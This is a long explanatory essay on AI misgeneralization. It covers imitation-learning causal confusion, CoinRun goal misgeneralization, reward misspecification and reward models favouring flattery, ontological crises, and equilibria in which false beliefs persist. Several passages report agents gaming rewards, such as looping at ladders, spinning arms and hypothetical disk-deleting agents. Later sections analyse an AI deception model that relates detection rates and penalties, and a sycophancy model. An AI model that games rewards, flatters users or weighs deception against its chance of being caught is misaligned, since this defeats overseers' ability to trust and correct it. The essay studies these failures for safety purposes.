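*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that a system can also draw false conclusions about the world from its own actions. In the paper's example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box, so a model trained on recordings of the expert learns that the opened box always contains the prize. If the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the correct probability is 1/2.

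The expert's choice was evidence because the expert knew the answer. The model's own choice is not. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ the result, the correct update is

$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(o \mid a, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

The mistaken update also multiplies the right-hand side by $P(a \mid \theta)$, as if the expert had chosen the model's action.

This factor can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues use a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08, but an imitator that counts its own pull as evidence raises it to 0.33. This happens because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best one, while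 a loss is only three times as likely if it is not. Each losing pull of arm 3 thus doubles the imitator's odds that arm 3 is best, compared with any other arm.

In one 20-round simulation, an imitator of this kind pulled the same wrong arm 19 times and won only 5 rounds. It settled on a wrong arm in two of its three simulations. With the correct update, the imitator was mostly pulling the best arm by the end of all three simulations.

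One remedy is to let the system act, ask the expert what they would have done at that point, and train on the answer. Recordings alone cannot supply these answers. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) describes a later proof that sequence models trained on their own behaviour can eventually match an expert who has hidden information, while methods that learn only from other data rely on misleading features. The problem is also small if the system's observations soon reveal the hidden information.

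A language model's earlier output becomes part of the text it uses to predict what comes next, so it can make the same mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and rewrote the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Accuracy also fell somewhat with an error-free history, so length explains part of the decline. Past errors affected larger models at least as much as smaller ones, but did not affect recent models that reason before answering.

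Repetition alone is not evidence of copying. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that repeat a tool call and get the same result. Deleting the record of the agent's last call from 300 histories raised the rate of immediate repeats from 3.3% to 48.8%. If the agents had been copying that call, the rate should have fallen. The record was helping the agents avoid repetition, although in a quarter of runs with summarized histories, the agent repeated a call that still appeared verbatim in its context.

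### Recent tests on cars and robots

Driving systems still use the car's own motion as a shortcut. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) notes that a simple network using the car's own state can outperform much more complex systems. Its benchmark gives a planner the same history with different destinations, so continuing the past motion cannot be right for all of them. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) says it is unclear whether the gains from adding language come from causal reasoning or from new shortcuts in the language.

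*PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) tests this kind of reliance directly. Its planner drives in a simulator and receives a list of objects instead of camera images, so the researchers could change one item at a time. The planner scored 92.4 on a standard driving benchmark, ahead of other learned planners. But when the researchers moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. When they removed the traffic cones and left the warning sign, it didn't react to the obstacle.

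They also rotated the car while oncoming traffic blocked the way around an obstacle. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planner's target speed jumped to normal driving speed. The expert had pulled out only when the road was clear, so the planner had learned to associate the car's angle with a clear road. Adding the car's current speed to the inputs might have fixed a separate braking problem, but it made driving worse overall in early tests. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute the decline to causal confusion.

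*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies similar tests to three robot policies that follow written instructions and succeed at least about 97% of the time on LIBERO. In one task, every training episode started with two burgers on the table, and the operator packed one before moving on to the fries. When the test started with only one burger, the policies skipped it and reached for the fries, as if they had already packed a burger.

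In another task, one policy picked the correct object only 5% of the time when asked for the red or the blue one. Random choice would give 50%, so the policy was responding to the instruction in the wrong way. It had learned "red" as a downward movement, and the red object was now at the top. The robots had seen all the objects and positions in training, so unfamiliar movements are an unlikely explanation.

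Changing the training data can confirm a diagnosis. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a real robot that pulls books from a shelf. In training, a white background usually accompanied a horizontal pull. After training, the robot often pulled horizontally in front of a white background even when another book was stacked on top, and the stacked book fell. One method, which compared failed with successful attempts, attributed the failures to the stacked book. Another traced them to demonstrations that combined a white background with a horizontal pull, and rebalancing the data raised the success rate from 44% to 84%.

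*CofactVLA* (2026) builds an intervention into the policy. A second branch runs with the instruction hidden to show what the robot would do based on the scene alone, and training suppresses that influence. The success rate rose by 52.3 percentage points in unfamiliar real-world conditions.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In these examples the policy copies an expert, so a false assumption about the expert is a natural explanation. The explanation is less clear for an agent trained on reward. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) always put the coin at the far right during training, then moved it to random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

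Counting collected coins can miss causal confusion, because an agent often runs into coins by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent collected the coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent.

Langosco and colleagues call the failure *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded. On this interpretation, the agent's goal is to go right. Another interpretation is that the agent wants the coin, or the reward it brings, and falsely believes that the coin is at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues themselves suggest that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new place.

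Their formal definition cannot distinguish between the readings. It involves testing whether the agent's path looks more like that of a reward-seeking agent than that of a fixed policy, then inferring which reward the agent was seeking. In the version they describe as popular, a path $\tau$ has probability proportional to $e^{R(\tau)}$, where $R(\tau)$ is the reward the path actually earns. The formula has no term for what the agent believes, so using it means attributing any competent mistake to the goal.

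Evidence from inside the agent is mixed. The agent consisted of an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates future reward. In 950 images, the critic gave high values near the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When no coin is there, a high value is a false prediction of reward, which supports the belief reading for the critic.

But the actor was not simply following that prediction. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. A belief that the reward is at the wall therefore can't explain the actor's choices, though a belief that the coin is always further right still could.

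Retraining does not show whether the agent had a false belief or a wrong goal either. Putting the coin in random places in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in these levels the agent both sees where coins can be and is rewarded for reaching them, so the training could correct either the belief or the goal.

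Two further experiments would be more informative:

| Experiment | If the agent has a false belief | If its goal is to go right |
|---|---|---|
| Teach it to locate coins in new levels without any reward, leaving the part that chooses actions unchanged | It goes to the coin | It still runs to the end |
| Find its internal estimate of the coin's position and change that estimate | It heads for the new position | Its path stays the same |

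A negative result would count as evidence only if the part of the agent that chooses actions can use the coin's position. An agent that always found coins at the end of the level may never have learned to use it.

*CoinRun* comes closest to the first experiment. An agent called ACE kept learning in the new levels without reward information and went back for coins that the standard agent missed. However, ACE used a different training algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate a change in belief. The standard agent's failure to turn back is also weak evidence of a goal error, because the networks Langosco and colleagues used have no memory and their agent could not remember passing a coin.

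"Its goal is to go right" is a good summary of the actor's behaviour on present evidence, but nobody has shown that the actor knew where the coin was and preferred to go elsewhere. The blog post *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* objects to the term "misgeneralization" for a related reason, that an agent may never have had the intended concept to generalize from. One reader replied that the "goal" just means whichever goal best predicts the system's behaviour. A researcher who helped write the formal definition conceded in the same discussion that the definition is flawed, partly because an agent's goal may depend on a world model that covers more than the game.

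### Changing one feature at a time

To find out which feature a policy relies on, an investigator has to break the correlations in its training data. Suppose the agent clearing the server learned from staff who checked that nobody needed a directory, added ".old" to its name and then deleted it. In the logs, every directory with the suffix had gone unopened for years, and every other directory was in recent use. An agent that responds to the suffix would therefore fit the logs just as well as one that responds to the date a directory was last opened.

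1. List the suspect features. Good candidates are effects of the expert's earlier actions, such as the brake light or the suffix, and anything that stayed constant in training, such as the coin's position. Include features that seem irrelevant, like the white background. For a learned reward, list features that accompanied high ratings.
2. Set each feature independently of the others. Here, that means creating test directories with all four combinations of name and date. Use values that the system has met separately in training, so that a failure is less likely to come from unfamiliar inputs. For a language model, changing a stated fact may also change what the model infers about the user's wishes.
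3. Record the first action in each case, before the agent's own behaviour can change the features. Repeat the test if the policy involves chance.
4. Compare each response with what the expert would do. A change in the action is a fault only if the expert would not have made it, and so is a missing change that the expert would have made.

Suppose the results are:

| | Opened yesterday | Unopened for years |
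|---|---|---|
| Name ends in ".old" | Deletes | Deletes |
| Ordinary name | Keeps | Keeps |

The agent acts on the suffix rather than the date, so a user who keeps current work in a directory called "thesis.old" will lose it. If the agent had deleted only the unopened directory with the suffix, it would be using both features. Changing one feature at a time from a single starting point can miss such combinations. Testing every combination is impractical when there are many features, but the investigator can set them at random and estimate the effect of each, as de Haan and colleagues did in their trial runs.

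The result identifies the feature but not the kind of error. The agent may take the suffix as a sign that nobody uses the directory, or it may favour deleting anything with that suffix. A belief-correction test can distinguish between these explanations if the agent takes a probability of use as an input. A cloned policy that sees only names and dates has no such input, so the investigator can show that it follows the suffix but not why.

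## Finding mistaken beliefs inside the reward

An agent can predict the world correctly and still do harm if the people who wrote its reward held a false belief. Suppose the staff who run the server want the overnight jobs to finish. They think jobs fail because the disk is full, so they reward an agent, E, for every gigabyte it deletes. In fact the jobs fail because of a faulty network cable. E knows about the cable and correctly predicts that deleting files won't save any jobs, but it deletes them anyway because it is rewarded for each gigabyte.

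The staff's belief error caused Agent E's goal error. A belief-correction test on the agent finds no false belief to correct. The useful test is to tell the staff about the cable and ask them to rewrite the reward. If they stop rewarding deleted gigabytes, the old reward contained a factual mistake.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

People often reward something because they think it leads to what they want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that records only that vegetables are good will cook more of them in both cases, although in the second Alice would prefer a healthier ice cream.

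To show how much damage this can do, they use an environment with three states and two actions, "move" and "stay":

| State | True reward per step | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | "Move" reaches the instrumental goal with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise fails; "stay" changes nothing |
| Instrumental goal (the means) | −1 | "Move" reaches the terminal goal; "stay" changes nothing |
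| Terminal goal (the end) | $M$ | The agent returns to the common state |

The agent should maximize its average reward per step, which it does by always moving. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $M = 100$, a round trip lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step.

Suppose the stated reward for the instrumental goal is +1 instead of −1. This is a hundredth of the reward for the terminal goal and seems a reasonable way to encourage progress. A round trip now scores 101 in 102 steps, or 0.99 per step, but staying at the instrumental goal scores 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the stated reward therefore goes to the instrumental goal and never leaves. Its true reward is −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

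If $\hat r_1$, $\hat r_2$ and $\hat r_3$ are the stated rewards for the three states in order, Marklund and colleagues show that the agent gets stuck whenever $\hat r_2 > \hat r_1$ and

$$\hat r_2 > \frac{\hat r_1 + \epsilon\,\hat r_3}{1+\epsilon}$$

They also measure how far a stated reward confuses means with ends. The *value* $V_*$ of a state is the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that an agent can expect from there if it acts optimally. A means has a high value even when its own reward is low. A stated reward *conflates* the two if, after rescaling or adding a constant, it equals

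$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta\,V_*$$

where $r$ is the true reward and $\beta$, the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. In the example, the instrumental goal's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, so even a small $\beta$ raises its stated reward a lot. The agent gets stuck once $\beta$ passes about 0.02. For large $M$ and small $\epsilon$ this threshold is roughly $\epsilon + 1/M$, so it can be as close to zero as we like. Marklund and colleagues prove the general result: however small the conflation, a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ produce the worst policy.

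In this example, the belief that an agent at the instrumental goal will soon reach the terminal goal can start out true, because it holds for any agent that keeps moving. It becomes false when the reward gives the agent a reason to stay at the instrumental goal.

Two features of the environment make it this sensitive. The agent cannot visit the high-reward states often, and it can visit some states with high value but well below average reward as often as it likes. If the agent could stay at the terminal goal, it would earn 100 per step there, and a reward of 1 for the means would do no harm. The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem in more complex environments with the same two features, but they have not proved this. They also doubt that real rewards fit their definition of conflation exactly.

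In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must cross a ladder to fetch a key and finish the level. An agent trained on a reward learned from people's choices stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely, because it could collect the learned reward there on every step, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

Agent E could find a similar loop by writing a large temporary file, deleting it and starting again. Rewarding the net change in free space prevents this, because writing the file then reduces the reward by as much as deleting it adds. This is a simple case of a method that Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999 for rewarding progress without changing which policy is best. If the staff also rewarded finished jobs, their false belief might slow the agent's learning, but it wouldn't change the best long-run policy, because the disk's size would limit the total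 reward for free space.

### How a false belief gets into a learned reward

Engineers often learn a reward from people's choices instead of writing it by hand. They show someone two short clips of behaviour, ask which is better, and fit a reward function that gives the preferred clip the higher total. This assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip, but people also consider what is likely to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore model a person's score for a clip that ends in state $s_T$ as

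$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Here $V$ is the person's own estimate of future reward, which may be wrong.

If people choose this way and the standard method ignores $V$, the method puts their expectations into the reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward equals $V$ plus a constant when each comparison is between two single steps from the same state and the comparisons link all the states. With this reward, the agent in the three-state example gets stuck for any $M$ above about 1.01 when $\epsilon = 0.01$ and people's expectations are accurate. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons would not help. When people compare longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

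The proof doesn't require $V$ to be accurate, so a false expectation enters the reward in the same way. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid and wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, so the person prefers clips of the robot heading left. A method that assumes the person understands the grid mistakenly assigns reward to something on the left.

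Their remedy is to fit $r$ and $V$ together and give the agent only $r$. $V$ then accounts for the shortcut the person expects, and $r$ still rewards reaching the treasure. In their simulations, this recovered the reward efficiently even when the simulated people had false beliefs. But their proof assumes that the person expects the events in a clip to have no permanent effect on the future, which excludes someone worried about losing the only copy of a file.

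### High accuracy on preferences, poor behaviour

A learned reward can also contain a false assumption that no person ever held. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, generated preferences automatically from a known true reward, which removed human beliefs as a source of error. Their tasks were *Reacher*, in which a robot arm must touch a target; *Feeding*, in which it brings food to a patient's mouth; and *Itch Scratching*, in which it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. They trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons for each task, optimized one policy for the learned reward and another for the true one, and compared the results:

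| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Task success with the learned reward | Task success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Weak optimization does not explain the failures. In Reacher, the unsuccessful policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and the successful one scored 3.4, so the optimizer had found the higher-scoring policy.

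The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun. The reward model's inputs included joint speed, which had no effect on the true reward but was slightly correlated with it in the training data. Spinning pushed joint speed far beyond anything in that data, so the small weight the model had wrongly given it produced a large score. This is the same causal confusion as in the imitating driver that relied on the brake light, except that the error is in the reward. Removing such distracting features greatly improved performance in Reacher.

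It did not help in Feeding, where the misleading feature mattered. The spoon nearly always approached the patient from the front, so "further towards the back of the head" and "closer to the mouth" meant almost the same thing in the training data. The reward model learned the first, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In a separate Feeding experiment, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model couldn't observe the food. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

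In the reward model, "further back is better" is a false prediction of which clip wins a comparison, but for the policy it is the goal. Better information about the spoon's location would only help the robot reach the back of the head more precisely.

Reward models for language models make similar mistakes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Reward models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges on 39.4% of the resulting pairs. On average, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The training data partly explain this, since people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest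 that length may also have become a stand-in for thoroughness, in which case the reward model scores a means as if it were an end.

Removing one false assumption from a reward can make the policy rely on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with a penalty for long answers. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), as intended. But average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues note that penalizing length discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers.

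They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect this. In their construction, four cases share the same original reward, corrected reward and test answers, and differ only in the starting language model. After optimization, the correction succeeds in one case. In another, it improves the true reward but also shifts a different bias. It fails in the other two, replacing one bias with another in one and removing something useful in the other. Even a test that used the true reward of every answer in the set would give the same result for all four. To tell them apart, an investigator has to examine what the optimized models write.

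### When a goal refers to part of an old world model

So far, the reward has linked the wrong thing to what people want. A deeper problem is that a goal may refer to things that exist only in a particular world model. Suppose an agent's goal is never to lose a directory that somebody uses, and it models the server as a set of separate directories. It then learns that the server stores blocks of data, that several directories can share a block, and that a directory is only a list of references to blocks. The agent's predictions have improved, but its old goal doesn't specify whether removing the list while keeping every block counts as losing the directory.

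An *ontology* is the set of states and objects in an agent's model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology with one in which its goal has no clear meaning. For example, suppose an agent must keep a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model with no clearly defined atoms, it needs a new way to work out which states have the right temperature.

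De Blanc proposes translating the goal from the old model to the new one by finding a mapping $\phi$ from each new state to a probability distribution over the old states, and a mapping back. The mappings are chosen so that each model predicts the other's transitions and observations as closely as possible. A new state's utility is then the average utility of the old states it maps to.

In his worked example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor with four positions, then discovers that there are five. A computer search matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and divided the new middle position almost equally between the old second and third positions. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other position had a utility of 0, as most people would expect.

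The same mapping gives a less obvious answer for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the new second position would have a utility of 1 and the new middle position about 0.5. The 0.5 comes from how well the two models match, which isn't evidence about what the designers wanted, and nobody judged the middle position to be half as good. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

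John Wentworth's blog post *The Pointers Problem* describes a similar difficulty for an AI system that tries to serve a person whose world model differs from its own. People care about *latent variables*, things they infer rather than observe directly, such as whether a stranger is happy. They care about the real state of these things, not just their own estimates. But some latent variables may correspond to nothing in the world. For example, a person can want ghosts to be happy, and if there are no ghosts, no fact about the world would satisfy that wish. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, a person's latent variables correspond to, and what it means for them to correspond.

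Both obvious solutions have drawbacks. If the system plans with the person's model, it inherits the person's false predictions. If it plans with its own model, that model may not include the things the person values. Asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds doesn't avoid the problem, because the system may learn to prefer worlds whose harms don't show up in the pictures.

The problem may be easier for concepts such as "tree" or "directory in use", which describe patterns that many different models would recognize. A capable language model may already represent what staff mean by "in use". But training must still make the agent act on that concept rather than on whatever else earned approval, such as an absence of complaints.

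This complicates belief correction, which assumes that a new belief doesn't change the agent's utilities. Telling an agent that one directory is in use changes a probability within its model, but telling it that directories are lists of shared blocks changes what its goal refers to. If the agent behaves differently after the second correction, the investigator can't tell whether it now predicts the consequences better or has a different goal.

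### Checking each rewarded item

For each item in the reward, the investigator asks the designers whether they would still want it if it led to nothing further. If they would not, the item is a means, and some belief connects it to what they do want. The investigator writes that belief down and looks for a case in which it is false:

| Item in the reward | Wanted if it led to nothing further? | Belief behind it | Case where means and end come apart |
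|---|---|---|---|
| Free disk space | No | Jobs fail because the disk is full | The disk is nearly empty and jobs still fail |
| Removal of files unopened for years | No | Nobody needs such files | A backup that people open only in an emergency |
| Completion of overnight jobs | No | A completed job produces usable results | A job that completes but writes an empty file |

As the last row shows, something that looks like an end can turn out to be another means. The questions could continue for a long time, so in practice the investigator stops when the designers can't think of a realistic case in which they would regret getting the item.

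Each case then becomes a test of the reward:

1. Build two versions of the situation, one with the means but not the end and one with the end but not the means. The designers should prefer the second. If the reward scores the first higher, it is treating the means as an end.
2. Change the end while keeping the means fixed, to check that the reward responds to what matters. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies this idea to language models, using answers in which another model has raised or lowered one real quality, such as factual accuracy.
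3. Look for loops. For any means that the agent can repeat, compare the reward per step for repeating it with the reward per step for finishing the task. In the three-state example these were 1 and 0.99, which is enough to predict the failure before any training.
4. Optimize a policy for the reward and examine what it does. In Tien and colleagues' experiments, only optimization revealed the spinning arm.

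The people who judge these cases may share the false belief of those who wrote the reward. Staff who blame the full disk will prefer a clip that ends with more free space, even if no job has finished. The investigator can reduce this problem by comparing clips that end in the same state. The term $V(s_T)$ in Marklund and Van Roy's formula is then the same for both clips and cancels, so the choice depends only on the rewards within them. If the clips cannot end in the same state, they should at least run long enough to show whether the jobs finish.

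An investigator can check what a goal refers to by keeping a set of concrete situations that the designers have already ranked, and having the agent rank them before and after any major change to its world model. If the agent's ranking changes but the designers' judgement does not, the new model has changed the goal. The old model will have been unable to describe some situations, such as a directory whose list of files is gone but whose data blocks remain, and the designers have to make a new decision about those.

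## Checking whether experience can correct the belief

Agent A deletes directories because it thinks each has a 0.05 chance of being in use, when the true figure is 0.3. If it deletes a hundred, about 30 of them will have been in use. An agent that counted the complaints would soon raise its estimate past 1/11, where deleting stops being worthwhile. So if Agent A is still deleting a year later, the investigator has to explain why experience hasn't corrected its estimate.

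The complaints may go to a help desk, so every deletion looks like a success to the agent. Or they may reach the agent, but its model cannot represent their cause. If the model is built on the assumption that nobody needs a file unopened for a month, the agent may attribute the complaints to the network. More of the same experience won't help in either case, because the agent needs different data in the first and a different model in the second.

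### Beliefs that the agent never tests

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) describes how false beliefs can last in games. In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player makes the best choice given their beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. Their beliefs about what would follow a move that nobody makes can be wrong, and can stay wrong because no player ever sees anything that contradicts them.

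Extreme caution can protect a false belief from correction better than extreme optimism. In an example from Ba (2021), *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, investors who are far too pessimistic about the stock market keep their money out of it, so they never learn that they are wrong. Investors who are far too optimistic buy shares and gradually learn the truth from their returns. In the same way, an agent that wrongly believes half of all directories are in use will delete none and keep its belief.

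Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Memento 3*, state the condition for an agent that writes its world model as a program and plans with it. Let $R$ be the set of histories that the agent reaches by following its own plans, and $E$ the set of histories after which the model wrongly predicts the result of the agent's next action. The model can survive indefinitely if

$$E \cap R = \emptyset$$

Suppose every wall an agent has seen stands in column 7 of a grid. "Boxes stop at walls" and "boxes stop at column 7" then fit its observations equally well. If the agent's plans never push a box towards a wall elsewhere, it will never find out which rule is right. Observations eliminate the rules they contradict but don't change the relative odds of the rest, so the agent's choice between these two depends on what it assumed at the start.

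Zhao and colleagues address this by keeping several models that fit the observations so far, grouping those that recommend the same plan, and picking a group at random to follow. Each new observation then tests all the models. They also tested a version with only one model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. It cleared every level of all 25 public games, so any untested false beliefs did not stop it there.

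### The best fit among wrong models

An agent can also collect plenty of evidence against its belief and still be unable to reach the truth. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) defines a stable state that covers this case. The agent takes the actions that are best given its beliefs, and those beliefs fit the resulting data as well as any others it can hold.

Let $P(\cdot \mid a)$ be the true distribution of outcomes after action $a$. The agent can represent only a family of alternatives $P_\theta(\cdot \mid a)$, one for each value of a parameter $\theta$. If its policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, the misfit of $\theta$ is the KL divergence between the true and predicted outcomes, averaged over the actions the agent takes:

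$$K(\pi,\theta) = \sum_a \pi(a)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

For a single agent, $\pi$ is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if there is a belief $\mu$ over the values of $\theta$ such that:

1. Every action that $\pi$ takes with positive probability maximizes expected utility under $\mu$.
2. Every $\theta$ to which $\mu$ gives positive probability minimizes $K(\pi,\theta)$.

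An action the agent never takes has zero weight in $K$, so the data don't constrain beliefs about it. If the family includes the truth, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. Otherwise, the agent's beliefs can be wrong even about the actions it takes regularly.

Esponda and Pouzo's example is an instructor who praises or criticizes students after a first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, and the feedback has no effect. Students usually do better after an unusually bad performance and worse after an unusually good one. The instructor overlooks this regression to the mean and assumes that the second performance equals the first plus an effect of the feedback, and so concludes that criticism helps and praise harms.

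The instructor also incurs a penalty for dishonest feedback, equal to a constant times the performance's distance from average. With a constant of 2, the instructor in equilibrium criticizes every performance less than about 0.88 standard deviations above average, which is 81% of them. An instructor with accurate beliefs would criticize only the worse half. The first instructor constantly uses both praise and criticism, yet could watch a million students without correcting the belief. Adding one parameter to the instructor's model, for how far a good first performance carries over to the second, would be enough for the instructor to learn that feedback does nothing.

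A false belief that survives isn't always harmful. In another of their examples, a worker wrongly thinks the tax rate on extra income is the same at every income. Their estimate of the rate is right on average around the income they earn, so they choose the right amount of work.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learner's behaviour settles, it settles into a Berk-Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium is defined using only immediate payoffs, but an agent that values information may run a test that a short-sighted one would skip. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) shows that looking further ahead can rule out some of these equilibria but adds no new ones, provided all the best-fitting models agree about the actions the agent takes. *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk-Nash Equilibria* (2026) extends the idea to the sequential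 problems of reinforcement learning, where each action also affects the next state.

Offering the agent a better model sometimes helps. Ba studies a learner that switches to a rival model once the rival explains the data better by a large enough margin. The instructor would eventually switch to a model that includes regression to the mean, because it fits the data better. Ba proves that a wrong model can withstand every possible rival only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium in which a learner can get stuck. The pessimistic investors are in such an equilibrium, because a correct model of the stock market makes the same predictions as theirs about money kept out of it.

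### Deceiving at a loss

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this theory to AI systems. In their model of deception, an agent repeatedly chooses between honesty, which pays $V_H$, and deception, which pays $V_S$ if it succeeds and $V_F$ if somebody catches it. The agent knows these payoffs but not the chance of being caught. Deception looks worthwhile as long as the agent puts that chance below

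$$p^* = \frac{V_S - V_H}{V_S - V_F}$$

Suppose successful deception is worth 10, honesty 6 and being caught 0. Deception is then the better choice only if the chance of being caught is below a threshold of 0.4. If the true chance is 0.6, deception earns 4 on average, 2 less than honesty. Now suppose the agent cannot estimate that chance at more than 0.3. It deceives and gets caught 60% of the time, but its estimate settles at 0.3, the closest it can get to the truth. It therefore expects deception to earn 7 and continues, losing an average of 2 per round compared with honesty.

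Xu and colleagues distinguish three cases by where the agent's range of possible beliefs lies relative to the threshold. They assume that honesty really is the better choice, as it is here:

| Possible beliefs about being caught | Belief after repeated deception | Xu and colleagues' result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 ("overconfident") | 0.3 | Only deception can last |
| 0.1 to 0.7 ("conflicted") | 0.6 | Honesty is an equilibrium, but deception remains "rationalizable" |
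| 0.5 to 0.9 ("pessimistic") | 0.6, if it ever deceived | Only honesty can last |

The overconfident agent wants the same things as the honest one, but its belief is wrong, which can make it look indifferent to punishment. If somebody catches it in 60 of 100 attempts, that record is more than 200 million times as likely under a true catch rate of 0.6 as under a rate of 0.3. The agent can't draw this conclusion, but anyone else can by comparing its predictions with its results.

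The conflicted case is less worrying than it sounds. An action is *rationalizable* if it belongs to a set in which each action is optimal under some belief that best fits the outcomes of actions in the set. Deception is rationalizable here because an honest agent collects no data about being caught, so an optimistic belief about the risk fits its record perfectly. But Esponda and Pouzo (2025), in *Berk-Nash Rationalizability*, prove that every action a learner keeps returning to is rationalizable, not the converse, so their result does not show that a learner will keep returning to deception.

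In this example, if an agent that remembers everything and updates by Bayes' rule kept deceiving, its estimate would approach 0.6 and it would stop. Once honest, it would receive no new data to make it optimistic again. Deception could return only if something else changed the belief, such as forgetting.

### Penalties and detection rates

Xu and colleagues conclude that the agent's range of possible beliefs determines whether it deceives, rather than the size of the penalty or the true risk. Their formula contradicts the part about penalties. If being caught is worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2. An agent whose beliefs can range only from 0.25 to 0.3 always deceives under the old penalty. Under the new one, it expects deception to earn between 4 and 5, less than the 6 for honesty, so it becomes honest without changing its belief. Raising the reward for honesty from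 6 to 8 also lowers the threshold to 0.2 and has the same effect.

The range of beliefs an agent can hold determines how large the penalty has to be. An agent that can't believe the risk of being caught is above 0.01 would need a penalty worse than −390, and no penalty deters an agent that is certain it won't be caught. The penalty also works only if the agent knows about it, which the model assumes.

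The claim about the true risk holds up better. With the original payoffs, raising the detection rate from 0.6 to 0.9 does not change the behaviour of an agent that cannot believe the rate is above 0.3. It still expects a payoff of 7, but now earns only 1. For the conflicted agent, the true rate does matter if it crosses the threshold. If the rate were 0.2, an agent that tried deception would learn that deception is worthwhile and continue.

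### Treating agreement and honesty as opposites

Xu and colleagues study a different kind of limit in a model of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Their agent either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them, then learns whether the user approved. It summarizes what users like in a single number, $\theta$. It believes that agreeing wins approval with probability $\theta$ and correcting with probability $1-\theta$, so it cannot represent users who like both.

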